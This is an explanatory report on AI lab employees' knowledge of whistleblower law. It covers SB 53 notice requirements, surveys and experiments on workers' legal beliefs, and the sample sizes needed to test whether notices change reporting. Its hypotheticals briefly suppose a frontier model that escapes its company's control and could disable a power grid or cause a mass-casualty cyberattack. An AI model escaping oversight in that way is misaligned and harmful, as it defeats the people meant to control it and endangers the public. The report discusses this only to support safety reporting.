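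Employees can know that a reporting channel exists without knowing how to find it, as one anecdote from 2024 shows. In a public online discussion, an Anthropic employee described how he would report a breach of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). He remembered that there was an anonymous channel and guessed that it had a shortcut link, but could not remember the link's name. He found it by searching the internal links that began with "rsp-".

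The link took him to a two-page policy and an outside reporting platform, which he could also have opened from a personal device or after leaving the company. He clicked through to the text box and stopped, since he had nothing to report. He then added alternative names for the link, so the next person should find it faster.

He wrote that in practice he would just post a concern in an internal chat channel, and that he was very confident colleagues would welcome it. He knew about the channel and trusted his employer, perhaps more than most of his colleagues do, since he was willing to defend the company's culture in public. His search also worked because he knew which policy he had in mind. Someone with a vaguer worry would not have known to look under "rsp-". His account doesn't show whether he knew which reports the law protects.

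### Why other AI workers keep quiet

In October 2026 the marketing agency Movchan published a poll of AI workers. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that 82% had kept quiet about a safety, capability or accuracy concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky, and 54% had done so more than once. When asked why, 42% said they feared being blacklisted in the industry and 40% said they feared losing equity or vesting.

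Marketing agencies often run polls to attract press coverage, so this one should be read with caution. "AI workers" could include people who build customer service chatbots for a bank as well as people who train frontier models. We can't tell whether the 82% applies to frontier labs without knowing how many people answered, how Movchan recruited them and where they worked. The question was also broader than the headline suggests. Someone who stayed silent when a demonstration exaggerated a product's abilities could count towards the 82%, even if she had no concern about safety.

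The reasons these workers gave are not evidence that they misunderstood the law. An employee who loses her job usually loses her unvested equity, even if the company lets her keep her vested equity, so she may fear for her equity because she has read her contract correctly. It is also reasonable for her to fear blacklisting, because a statute can give her a claim against the employer that fired her, but she may never find out why the next company turned her down.

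Nearly a quarter of respondents thought that their company overstated what its AI could do. If investors heard the same claims, an employee might be able to report them to the SEC. Respondents may not have noticed this option, which an engineer would miss by looking only for a law about AI.

The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) reports on in-depth interviews with AI and software engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research organisations, but does not give the number interviewed. The engineers readily identified problems such as inaccurate outputs and unfair automated decisions. Many could also describe safeguards they wanted to add but lacked the authority, time or support to add them, a situation the researchers call "ethical awareness without ethical agency".

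Alessia Vlasceanu, who led the study, concluded that training individual engineers harder would make little difference, because their organisations reward speed and put those who raise concerns at a disadvantage. That may be true of the safeguards the engineers wanted to build. But an engineer who cannot change a product may still have a legal right to report it, and if she doesn't know this, she will feel more powerless than she is. The interviews were about ethics, not law, so they can't show how often that happens. The researchers plan a larger survey, which could include questions about legal rights.

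### What a test of legal knowledge would need

The table shows whether each source measures employees' awareness of a right or channel, their ability to judge whether it covers a concern, or their trust that the employer will respect it.

| Source | Knows it exists | Can judge whether it covers her concern | Expects the employer to respect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIWI's interviews and 2025 survey | Yes, for company channels | Only indirectly, through confidence in judging risks | Yes |
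| AIWI's survey with Coventry University | Probably, for disclosure channels | Perhaps, through how staff evaluate concerns | Probably, through barriers to speaking up |
| The Anthropic employee's account | Yes, for one company channel | No | Yes, for one person |
| Movchan's poll, reported by Mousicos | No | No | Yes, through reasons for silence |
| University of Manchester interviews | No | No | Yes, through the professional cost of raising concerns |

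None of these sources has tested legal knowledge directly. Researchers could do this by describing specific disclosures and asking employees whether the law protects each one. For example, they could ask whether a product engineer in San Francisco is protected if she tells the Attorney General that a release that breaks no law might kill 40 people. They would also have to ask where each respondent works, because the correct answer may differ between California and New York.

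Asking employees whether they understand their rights would not be enough to measure what they know, because they could mistakenly say yes. Koch thought that OpenAI's 2024 policy read well, but that an insider could confidently follow it without realising that she was exposing herself to serious risk.

### What workers elsewhere get wrong

For *Bargaining with Imperfect Information* (1997), the law professor Pauline Kim described various dismissals to more than 300 unemployed workers in Missouri and asked whether each was legal. Firing an at-will employee out of personal dislike is generally legal, but 89% of respondents thought it was illegal.

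Kim repeated the exercise in California and New York for *Norms, Learning, and Law* (1999), and workers there also greatly overestimated their protection. She argued that they were confusing the law with a widely shared norm that an employer should have a good reason to fire someone. A lab employee in California who thinks this way would consider it unfair to be punished for warning a newspaper about a serious danger, and would wrongly expect the law to protect her.

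*The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (2020), by Evan Starr, J.J. Prescott and Norman Bishara, found workers making the opposite kind of mistake. It used a survey of about 11,500 people in the American labour force to study noncompete agreements, which forbid employees from leaving to work for a competitor. Some states, including California, generally refuse to enforce these agreements. Even there, workers who had signed one were less likely to move to a competitor, and they often gave the agreement as an important reason for turning down a competitor's offer. Those who thought a lawsuit was likely were more likely to give this reason.

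People who sign noncompetes may differ from those who don't in ways that also affect whether they change jobs, so the comparison cannot prove that the agreements made people stay. The reasons workers gave are more direct evidence. Prescott and Starr later found that about 70% of workers with unenforceable noncompetes thought they were enforceable. They also ran an experiment on what happens when workers learn the truth.

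So workers can overestimate both how much the law protects them and how much their contracts restrict them. Kim's respondents made the first mistake by relying on their sense of fairness, while workers with noncompetes made the second by relying on a document they had signed. A lab employee could make both. She might wrongly assume that the law would protect a leak to a newspaper and that her NDA stops her from calling a regulator.

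Most lab staff are probably more likely to think a lawful disclosure is forbidden than to think an unlawful one is allowed. Their contracts mention confidentiality repeatedly, and companies have sued or dismissed people over it, which makes the restriction easy to remember. This is an inference from other workplaces, and nobody has measured it in a lab.

American federal employees should be well informed, since whistleblower law has covered them for decades and their agencies have a legal duty to tell them about it. In 2011 the US Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal staff, published *Blowing the Whistle*, based on a 2010 survey of about 42,000 of them. The board asked whether agencies had educated staff about their rights but did not test their knowledge of the law, so the answers show what employees remembered being taught, not whether they could apply it.

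About a third of federal employees who thought someone had identified them as the source of a report said they then experienced threats or reprisals. The board had found much the same in 1992. Federal employees also cared more about whether their agency would act on a report than about whether they would escape unpleasant consequences. AIWI found that none of its respondents was confident the government would act. If lab employees have the same priorities as federal employees, this lack of confidence may explain more of their silence than any misunderstanding of the law does.

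In Britain, YouGov polls commissioned over many years by the whistleblowing charity Protect have repeatedly found that many workers do not know whether the law protects whistleblowers or whether their employer has a whistleblowing policy. This is true even though British whistleblower law has been in force since 1999 and covers every industry. Like AIWI, Protect has mostly measured whether people know that a law or policy exists. A worker who knows there is a law may still not know that it sometimes protects disclosures to the press.

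Outten & Golden's *Trust @Work* (2026) reports a more recent American poll of 1,051 employed adults. It found that 44% did not know of government whistleblower programmes such as the SEC's, and 33% said that fear of the consequences would stop them from reporting problems at work. A polling company surveyed them in November 2025 and weighted the results by age, sex, region, race and education. Outten & Golden is a law firm that represents whistleblowers, so it gains if people think they need advice.

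The true level of ignorance may be higher than 44%. The pollsters asked people about programmes "such as the SEC Whistleblower Program", which could prompt them to say they had heard of them, and didn't ask them to explain what the programmes cover. The 44% also isn't comparable with AIWI's 55%, because the first measures awareness of government programmes and the second measures awareness of an employer's own policy.

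People aged 35 to 44 were more likely than average to know of the government programmes (nearly 63%, against 56% of all respondents), but they were also slightly more likely to say that fear would stop them from reporting (35%). These are group averages, so they can't show whether the people who knew about the programmes were the ones who were afraid. But they give no sign that knowing about a programme is enough to make people feel safe.

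### Do lab employees probably know more than other workers?

Lab employees are probably more likely than most workers to know that some legal protection exists, but they may be no better at judging whether it covers a particular concern.

Publicity is the best reason to expect AI lab employees to know more about their rights. Since 2024 they have followed the dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements, the Right to Warn letter, the passage of SB 53 and the dismissals of October 2026, all involving their own industry and sometimes their own colleagues. Such news can prompt employees to look up their obligations, as Sofia Liguori's resignation did at Google DeepMind.

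Publicity about SB 53 can also mislead employees. An engineer who reads that California now protects AI whistleblowers could easily assume that the law protects her, even if she is not a covered employee, and so might not ask a lawyer.

Lab employees are also highly educated, and most could read a statute without much trouble. Knowing which one to read is harder, because the relevant rules are spread over several state and federal statutes. Technical training doesn't help with this, and it might even mislead someone who is used to reasoning from first principles into concluding, like Kim's respondents, that a dismissal must be illegal because it is unreasonable.

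Money should help lab employees learn their rights more than education does. Many can afford several hours of a good employment lawyer's time, which most of the unemployed workers in Kim's study could not. Free help exists, but more than 90% of AIWI's respondents knew of no organisation that offers it. Koch found that insiders doubted whether a lawyer would understand a technical concern. An employee who could easily pay for advice may therefore not seek it until she is in trouble.

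The law is harder for AI lab employees to know partly because much of it is new. No court appears to have decided who counts as a covered employee under SB 53, so even an expert can only give an opinion. Federal employees, by contrast, can consult decades of decisions about what their law protects.

The categories are also harder to apply than those in most industries. Koch told The Cognitive Revolution that the path is fairly easy when something is clearly illegal, but that insiders struggle with the grey zones. His example was internal deployment, in which a company uses a powerful model itself before releasing it. He thought nobody had settled what was acceptable there. An engineer who finds that an unreleased model behaves strangely has few past cases to compare it with, unlike an accountant who finds a false invoice.

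Labs also employ people in several countries and move some of them between offices. If these employees judge the law by what seems fair, as Kim's respondents did in three states, they will tend to expect the same protection everywhere. A researcher in San Francisco would then be much more mistaken than one in London, because British law is closer to what most people would probably consider fair.

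Labs keep changing what they ask their staff to do. In late September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a White House accord that commits companies to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, according to Koch and his co-authors. What employees learned about confidentiality when they joined may not cover what they can share with an auditor or evaluator.

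## Do notices of disclosure rights change what employees do?

Employers can try to correct mistaken beliefs about whistleblower law by telling staff accurately what it says, and several laws require them to do so. A covered employee at a lab in San Francisco may receive a notice under SB 53, see a general whistleblower poster, get a yearly letter about workers' rights, and sign a contract that mentions trade secret immunity. No published study has tested whether any of these leads lab staff to report more or to choose safer recipients. Studies of other workers suggest that accurate information changes beliefs more easily than behaviour.

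### What SB 53 requires

Section 1107.1(d) of California's Labor Code, reproduced by FindLaw, requires every frontier developer, large or small, to give its covered employees "clear notice" of their rights and responsibilities. A company can choose between two methods:

- It keeps a notice on display in every workplace, makes sure that new covered employees receive an equivalent notice, and periodically sends one to those who work remotely.
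- It sends each covered employee a written notice at least once a year, and makes sure that all of them receive and acknowledge it.

Some summaries confuse these alternatives. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* presents both the posting and the yearly acknowledged notice as compulsory, and says all employees must be notified rather than only covered ones. It also gives the law's threshold for property damage as "one billion dollars ($1,000,000)". AIWI made a similar mistake about the notices when it criticised OpenAI's policy for not committing to an annual notice that must be "displayed at all times". OpenAI need not send a yearly notice if it keeps one on display and also notifies new and remote staff.

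A company that follows one of these summaries will do more than the law requires, which harms nobody. But an employee who has never received a yearly letter may read a summary and wrongly conclude that her company is breaking the law.

The two methods also reach different people. A poster in the office kitchen reaches salespeople and contractors as well as the safety team, so the company does not have to reveal whom it regards as covered. A yearly letter is harder to miss, but the company has to decide who receives it. An engineer who doesn't get one may conclude that SB 53 does not protect her, although only a court can decide that. Sending the letter to everyone, with an explanation of who is probably covered, would avoid this problem at almost no cost.

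Using one of the methods may not be enough, because the statute requires clear notice "including by" one of them. A company that displayed an incomprehensible poster would arguably still be in breach. The notice must also cover employees' "responsibilities", which is odd because section 1107.1 does not oblige anyone to report anything. A company could fill that gap with reminders about confidentiality, which nervous employees might remember better than their rights.

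Section 1107.1 does not direct the state to write a model notice, so each lab has to explain a new and partly ambiguous law in its own words, and its lawyers have little reason to go beyond the statutory text. The section also sets no specific penalty for failing to give employees notice.

### Other notices that lab staff may receive

California has long required employers to display a notice listing employees' rights under its general whistleblower laws. A 2024 law, AB 2299, made the state's Labor Commissioner write a model notice. According to SHRM, a professional body for human resources managers, the notice must use type larger than 14 point and include the number of the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline. Since January 2025, employers who post the model notice automatically comply with the posting requirement.

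The version of the poster that the California Department of Industrial Relations offered in April 2025 lists remedies such as reinstatement and lost wages. It also includes a hotline for reporting possible violations of statutes, rules or regulations, or of a company's fiduciary duties to its shareholders, investors or employees. That fits section 1102.5, but a safety researcher who read only this poster would not learn that SB 53 may also protect her for reporting a danger that breaks no law.

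SB 294, the Workplace Know Your Rights Act, required employers to give all their California employees a stand-alone written notice of their rights by February 1, 2026. Employers must repeat the notice every year and give it to each new hire (Ezeolu, Gillespie and Manoharan, *Key California Employment Laws to Prepare for in 2026*, 2026). The notice mainly covers workers' compensation, immigration checks, union activity and encounters with law enforcement at work. An employee who receives it could reasonably assume that it is the only yearly notice of her rights, and not look for one about AI.

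The Defend Trade Secrets Act requires employers to give notice of immunity in the contract or in a policy that the contract mentions. This requirement applies to contracts made or updated since May 11, 2016, including those with contractors and consultants.

An employer that omits the notice cannot recover punitive damages or lawyers' fees if it sues that worker under the Act. Punitive damages can otherwise reach twice the ordinary damages if the worker acted wilfully and maliciously. Suppose a company wins $1 million in ordinary damages from a former engineer whose contract lacked the notice. It still collects the $1 million but loses the chance of up to another $2 million plus its fees. The penalty therefore doesn't affect a company that never sues, even if its contracts have scared hundreds of people out of speaking up.

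Federal contractors must also tell employees in writing about their whistleblower rights. Labs that sell to the government under ordinary contracts may have to give their staff this notice. However, the Pentagon has also bought AI through more flexible agreements, and the usual contract clauses do not automatically apply to those.

Other states are adding notices too. Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026) defines a covered employee much as California does. Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law* explains that all frontier developers must give employees clear notice of their rights. The protections took effect on October 1, 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Regulation*. New York requires employers to post a notice about its general whistleblower statute, which protects far more people.

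Illinois's whistleblower duties for frontier developers begin on January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an anonymous internal channel, monthly updates and quarterly summaries for directors as going beyond California's approach, but California's SB 53 already requires all three. It also says New York lacks whistleblower provisions "entirely". That may be true of the state's frontier AI law, but an engineer in Manhattan could easily conclude that she has no protection, when New York's protection is broader than California's. Even employees who do their own research may therefore be misinformed about their rights.

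| Notice | Who should receive it | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Covered employees of frontier developers | Reports of catastrophic risk or breaches of SB 53 |
| California's general poster | Employees in California | Reports of lawbreaking |
| SB 294 letter | Employees in California | Other workplace rights |
| Defend Trade Secrets Act | Workers who sign confidentiality terms | Immunity for confidential reports of suspected lawbreaking |
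| Connecticut's frontier AI law | Employees of frontier developers | Reports of catastrophic risk |
| New York's general poster | Employees in New York | Reports of lawbreaking or serious danger |

### What have labs and the Attorney General published?

No frontier lab appears to have published the notice it gives covered employees under SB 53. The closest public document is OpenAI's 2026 policy, which, as AIWI notes, refers to the law and links to the Attorney General's whistleblower page. That link at least shows staff which Attorney General to contact, which Luskin found unclear in the statute. But a link in a 13-page policy is easy to overlook, and people outside OpenAI can only guess what notices its staff have seen.

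There are no official figures for 2026 either, because the Attorney General's annual reports on covered employees' disclosures don't start until January 2027. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* (Public.Law), each report goes to the Legislature and the Governor and must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security or an employee's confidentiality.

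The first report will show whether covered employees have used the law at all, but not whether notices worked, because nobody will know how many disclosures there would have been without them. It covers only reports that the Attorney General has reviewed, so a salesperson who reports a breach under section 1102.5 may not appear in it. If there are very few disclosures, the Attorney General may have to omit most of the detail, because a description of the concern could identify the lab and then the employee.

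### How does a notice lead to a report?

Suppose a security engineer in San Francisco believes her company's next model could escape the company's control and disable a power grid. A notice of her disclosure rights can change what she does only if she receives it, reads it, understands it, applies it to her own case, trusts it and acts on it.

A legal duty to notify employees is weak evidence that they have been notified. An employee may never receive the notice because she works from home, joined between mailings, or is missing from the company's list of covered employees. Notification involved even more steps under a pilot programme that Congress created to protect employees of federal contractors. Agencies had to write a clause into contracts, and contractors then had to inform their staff. In *Contractor Whistleblower Protections Pilot Program* (2017), the US Government Accountability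 Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded that the programme needed improvements, including in how departments made sure that this information reached employees.

An employee who receives a notice of her disclosure rights may click "acknowledge" without reading it. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 university students to join a fictitious social network. About three quarters skipped the privacy policy, and 98% missed a clause in the terms of service that required them to give up their first-born child. Employees have more reason to read a short notice about their jobs than those students had to read the policies, but the result is still a reason not to treat SB 53's signed acknowledgements as proof that employees know their rights.

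An employee may receive a notice months before she needs it. If she reads it carefully in January and notices a problem in August, she will probably remember only that some law exists. A permanent page that she can find without asking anyone would help her more than a well-written email that she has deleted.

An employee may also read the notice and not understand it, especially if the company has copied the wording of the statute. In an honest notice, the company would warn her that "a federal authority" may not include a member of Congress, and advise her to report to the Attorney General if she wants to be sure. A company lawyer might hesitate to put that in writing because it could look like an invitation to report.

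The hardest step for an employee is probably applying the notice to her own case. SB 53 gives two different definitions of a critical safety incident. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, the theft of a model's weights counts for the company's own incident reports only if someone dies or is injured. Greenberg Traurig correctly reports that the Labor Code definition, which determines who is a covered employee, also includes theft that causes property damage. If a company mistakenly put the incident-report definition in its notice, an engineer who guards the weights against financially motivated thieves might think the law did not cover her.

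News coverage could also mislead an engineer. Publicity about SB 53 can make her overestimate her protection, but if she saw only the headline of Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025), she might assume that the law protects nobody. A few worked examples in the notice would best correct these mistakes. For instance, the notice could explain that a covered employee who reasonably fears a mass-casualty cyberattack by an uncontrolled model may tell the Attorney General, but that no California statute protects her if she tells a reporter.

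The employee must then trust the notice, which will be difficult if her contract contradicts it, as D. E. Shaw's agreements contradicted what the firm had told its staff about regulators. At OpenAI, the dismissals of October 2026 may have made a stronger impression on staff than any posted notice. She may also want to know who will see her report. Under SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, the Attorney General may pass covered employees' reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets, security and public safety. A notice saying that only the Attorney General would read her report would therefore be wrong.

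Even if she gets this far, she may decide not to report because she doubts that officials will understand her evidence, or thinks her career would suffer even if she won a lawsuit. She may also have a better option, such as taking the notice to her manager. If the manager fixes the problem, the notice has worked even though no agency hears about it.

Losses at each step compound quickly. If 80% of the employees who ought to report got through each of the six steps, only about 26% would get through all of them (0.8^6). If every employee received the notice, this would rise to just 33%. The 80% is invented, and people who pass one step are probably more likely to pass the next, but compounding losses explain why a company can comply fully with SB 53 and see little change.

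### What happens when workers learn the truth about a contract

The closest test of a notice is Prescott and Starr's experiment on noncompete agreements, which many workers wrongly think are enforceable. In *Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability* (2024), they told workers whether the law would enforce the agreement and measured their beliefs and what they expected to do if another job came up.

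The information changed workers' beliefs about the law, which affected how they thought they would respond to a competing offer. But some people who knew that a court would not enforce their noncompete still took it into account in their decision.

They had understandable reasons to do so, since an employer can sue over a term even if it will probably lose, and a worker may feel bound by her word whatever a judge would think. Both reasons apply to a lab employee who learns that her NDA cannot stop her from contacting the Attorney General. She may accept that this is the law and still feel that going to the authorities would betray her colleagues.

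This is the best available evidence on notices because the researchers changed what people knew without changing the law. But the workers only said what they would do, and people often act less boldly than they predict. Taking a better job also benefits the worker, while a safety report at an AI lab mostly benefits strangers, so a notice that removes one obstacle might affect reporting less than it affects job changes.

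The correction was also simple. A worker who learns that her noncompete is unenforceable can use that information at once. The accurate message for a lab engineer would be that the law protects her if she is a covered employee, has reasonable cause, and tells one of the listed recipients. Researchers who gave her that message might find that she knew more about the law but was no more certain whether it protected her.

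### What happens when the law changes

In *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (2022), Jason Sockin, Aaron Sojourner and Evan Starr studied changes to the law itself. California, New Jersey and Illinois had passed laws that stopped companies from using NDAs to hide certain unlawful conduct at work, such as sexual harassment. The researchers compared employer reviews on the website Glassdoor before and after the change with reviews from places without such laws. Workers became more willing to post negative information about their employers after the laws took effect.

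This evidence comes from the real behaviour of large numbers of people, so in one respect it is stronger than an experiment about intentions. It also suggests that NDAs had been holding back criticism that the public would have found useful. But it cannot isolate the effect of a notice, because some workers may have read about the laws in the news, others may have signed a narrower contract, and companies may have stopped threatening people. A state that posted notices without changing the law might see a much smaller effect.

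Writing an anonymous review is also much easier than reporting a dangerous model, because a reviewer needs no evidence and can finish in ten minutes. Anonymity protects a reviewer better than it protects a lab employee whose evidence could identify her.

Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel compared several kinds of legal rule in *The Incentives Matrix* (2010), using a series of survey experiments with more than 2,000 employees. Respondents read about misconduct at a company. Some were told that the law protected employees from retaliation, while others were told that it offered a reward, imposed a duty to report, or made employees liable for staying silent. They then predicted whether they and others would report the misconduct.

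The effect of each rule depended on how respondents felt about the misconduct. When people already had a strong moral reason to report, offering money could be unnecessary or even make them less willing, perhaps because it made a matter of conscience look like a transaction. A legal duty could work better than a reward in such cases. This is relevant to SB 53 because a lab safety researcher who fears mass casualties already has a very strong moral reason to report.

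A lab could use this finding without waiting for a new law by making it part of a safety researcher's job to report suspected catastrophic risks, and stating that duty in the same notice as her rights. Someone who feels awkward about complaining might find it easier to report a concern if her employer has formally asked her to. But the company might later blame her for not reporting sooner, so it would have to rule out punishment for honest misjudgement.

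Feldman and Lobel's respondents reacted to rules that the researchers had just explained to them, as if everyone had received and read a perfect notice. The experiments therefore help show which rules might motivate people who know about them, but not whether people will learn about the rules in the first place.

### Does protection encourage unfounded reports?

Companies worry that publicising whistleblower rights will attract false claims, particularly from people who expect to lose their jobs. Lydia Mechtenberg, Gerd Muehlheusser and Andreas Roider tested this in a laboratory experiment, *Whistleblower Protection* (2020). Participants played for money as employers, who could break the rules; employees, who could report truthfully or make a false accusation; or prosecutors, who decided whether to investigate.

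The researchers varied how easily an employee could obtain protection. Under "belief-based" protection, which was easy to get, employees made more truthful reports and more fraudulent ones. The fraudulent reports made prosecutors less willing to investigate, which weakened the deterrent to employers. A stricter "fact-based" rule reduced these problems.

The companies' worry therefore has some basis. If a notice persuaded fifty people to send the Attorney General unfounded accusations, an engineer with real evidence might wait longer for an answer. SB 53 is closer to the belief-based rule, since an employee needs reasonable cause for her belief but does not have to be right.

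A fact-based rule would work badly for frontier AI, however. In the experiment, an employer either had broken the rules or had not, and an investigation could reveal which. A researcher who warns that a model might kill thousands of people is making a forecast. If the company fixes the model and the disaster never happens, she cannot prove that she was right. A law that covered only reports of confirmed dangers would therefore protect her only after a disaster.

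The false reports in the experiment were also deliberate lies by players who wanted to keep their positions. A clear notice could reduce honest mistakes, such as an engineer misreading a test result, by explaining what counts as reasonable cause. SB 53 also offers some defence against tactical reports, because a company can still discipline or dismiss an employee for conduct unrelated to her retaliation claim, even if she wins temporary relief from a court.

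Like the Glassdoor research, this experiment tests a change in the rules. The researchers told participants which rule applied to them, so nobody failed to report because they didn't know the rule.

| Research | What differed | What the researchers measured | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescott and Starr | What workers knew about their noncompete | Beliefs and intended behaviour | Information |
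| Sockin, Sojourner and Starr | State limits on NDAs | Reviews on Glassdoor | A change in law, with any publicity and new contracts that came with it |
| Feldman and Lobel | The legal rule in a hypothetical case | Predicted reporting | Different laws, among people who know them |
| Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider | How easily employees got protection | True and false reports in a game | Different laws, among people who know them |
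| GAO | Nothing, since it was an audit | How agencies carried out the programme | Delivery of information |

None of this research tracked whether employees who received a real notice went on to make a real report. A lab could try, but the small sample would be a problem.

### How large would a trial have to be?

The natural design is to give a better notice to some employees, chosen at random, and compare how many people in each group report over a year. Researchers usually choose a sample size that gives the trial 80% power at 5% significance, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of the expected size and a 5% chance of finding an effect when there is none.

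If p₁ is the share who would report with the ordinary notice and p₂ is the share with the better one, the number of people needed in each group is approximately:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level. The square at the end of the formula matters most, because halving the difference the trial has to detect roughly quadruples the number of people it needs.

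Suppose 1.5% of staff normally make a report of any kind in a year, and the better notice raises this by a quarter, to 1.875%. To detect such a small difference, the trial needs about 18,500 people in each group, or 37,000 altogether. About 347 people would report in the group given the better notice, compared with about 278 in the other group. A smaller trial could easily miss that difference because the number of reports normally varies from year to year. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably employ fewer than 37,000 people.

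The assumed 1.5% is plausible. NAVEX, the company whose tool Anthropic uses for anonymous reports, found a median of 1.57 reports per 100 employees among its customers in 2023. Using 1.57% instead would lower the requirement slightly, to about 17,700 per group. But NAVEX's figure counts reports rather than people, and many of the reports are ordinary complaints about colleagues or managers.

Reports about catastrophic risk must be much rarer. If only 0.2% of staff made one in a year, detecting a 25% increase in that rate would take about 141,000 people per group. A company that ran such a trial on its own safety staff would have far too few people to learn much about whether notices affect reporting, even if it found "no significant effect".

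A longer trial would help somewhat. If different people report each year, an annual reporting rate of 1.5% becomes 4.5% over three years, and the required sample falls to about 6,000 per group. But in three years, many participants would have left the frontier lab where they worked, and the law would probably have changed.

A lab could instead test only for large effects. With 2,500 people in each group, a trial could reliably detect a rise from 1.5% to about 2.6%, an increase of roughly three quarters. Nothing in the research on noncompetes suggests that a notice alone would have an effect that large.

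### What a lab could usefully test

A notice's effect on knowledge is far easier to study than its effect on reporting. Suppose 40% of employees can correctly say whether the law protects a particular disclosure, and a better notice raises this to 60%. By the same formula, a trial would need about 95 people per group to detect the difference, and a single lab could run it in a week.

Assigning whole teams rather than individuals would be sensible because colleagues forward emails to each other, but it would require larger groups. People on the same team tend to give similar answers, so each extra person adds less information. With teams of ten, and 5% of the variation in answers due to differences between teams, the trial would need 45% more people, or about 138 per group. Most frontier labs could still manage that.

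A California lab could not lawfully withhold notice from some covered employees to test its effect, but it could give everyone a compliant notice and add worked examples for half of them. That comparison is also more useful, because the law already requires a notice but lets the company decide how to write it.

Researchers should include questions about disclosures that the law does not protect. Otherwise, a notice that made employees think every disclosure was protected would score very well. For example, they could ask safety staff whether the law protects sending the same evidence to the Attorney General, to an outside evaluator and to a journalist. They should ask again some months later, because an employee is unlikely to discover a dangerous model right after reading the notice.

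Counting reports could mislead for the same reason. A good notice might persuade one engineer to contact the Attorney General and another to see a lawyer before she sends confidential files to a friend at a safety organisation. Both would be better off, but the company's report count might rise by only one. A trial could detect smaller changes in visits to a page about legal rights, requests for independent advice and anonymous questions, because these would happen more often than reports.

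To compare the groups, the company would need to know which notice each reporter had received, and in a small team that could help identify the reporter. The company could give each group a separate link to the reporting channel, but the groups would have to be large and an outside researcher should hold the data. Employees would also have good reason not to click on "how to contact the Attorney General" if they suspected that the company was tracking who did.

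Labs could also pool their results, which would allow a larger trial and make it harder to trace an answer to one person. They would need to use the same questions and adjust the correct answers for each respondent's location. Comparing states as their laws take effect would probably be easier, but the results could be hard to interpret. Connecticut's protections began on the same day that news broke of OpenAI's dismissals, so any change in what lab employees did that autumn could have come from the dismissals rather than from a notice.
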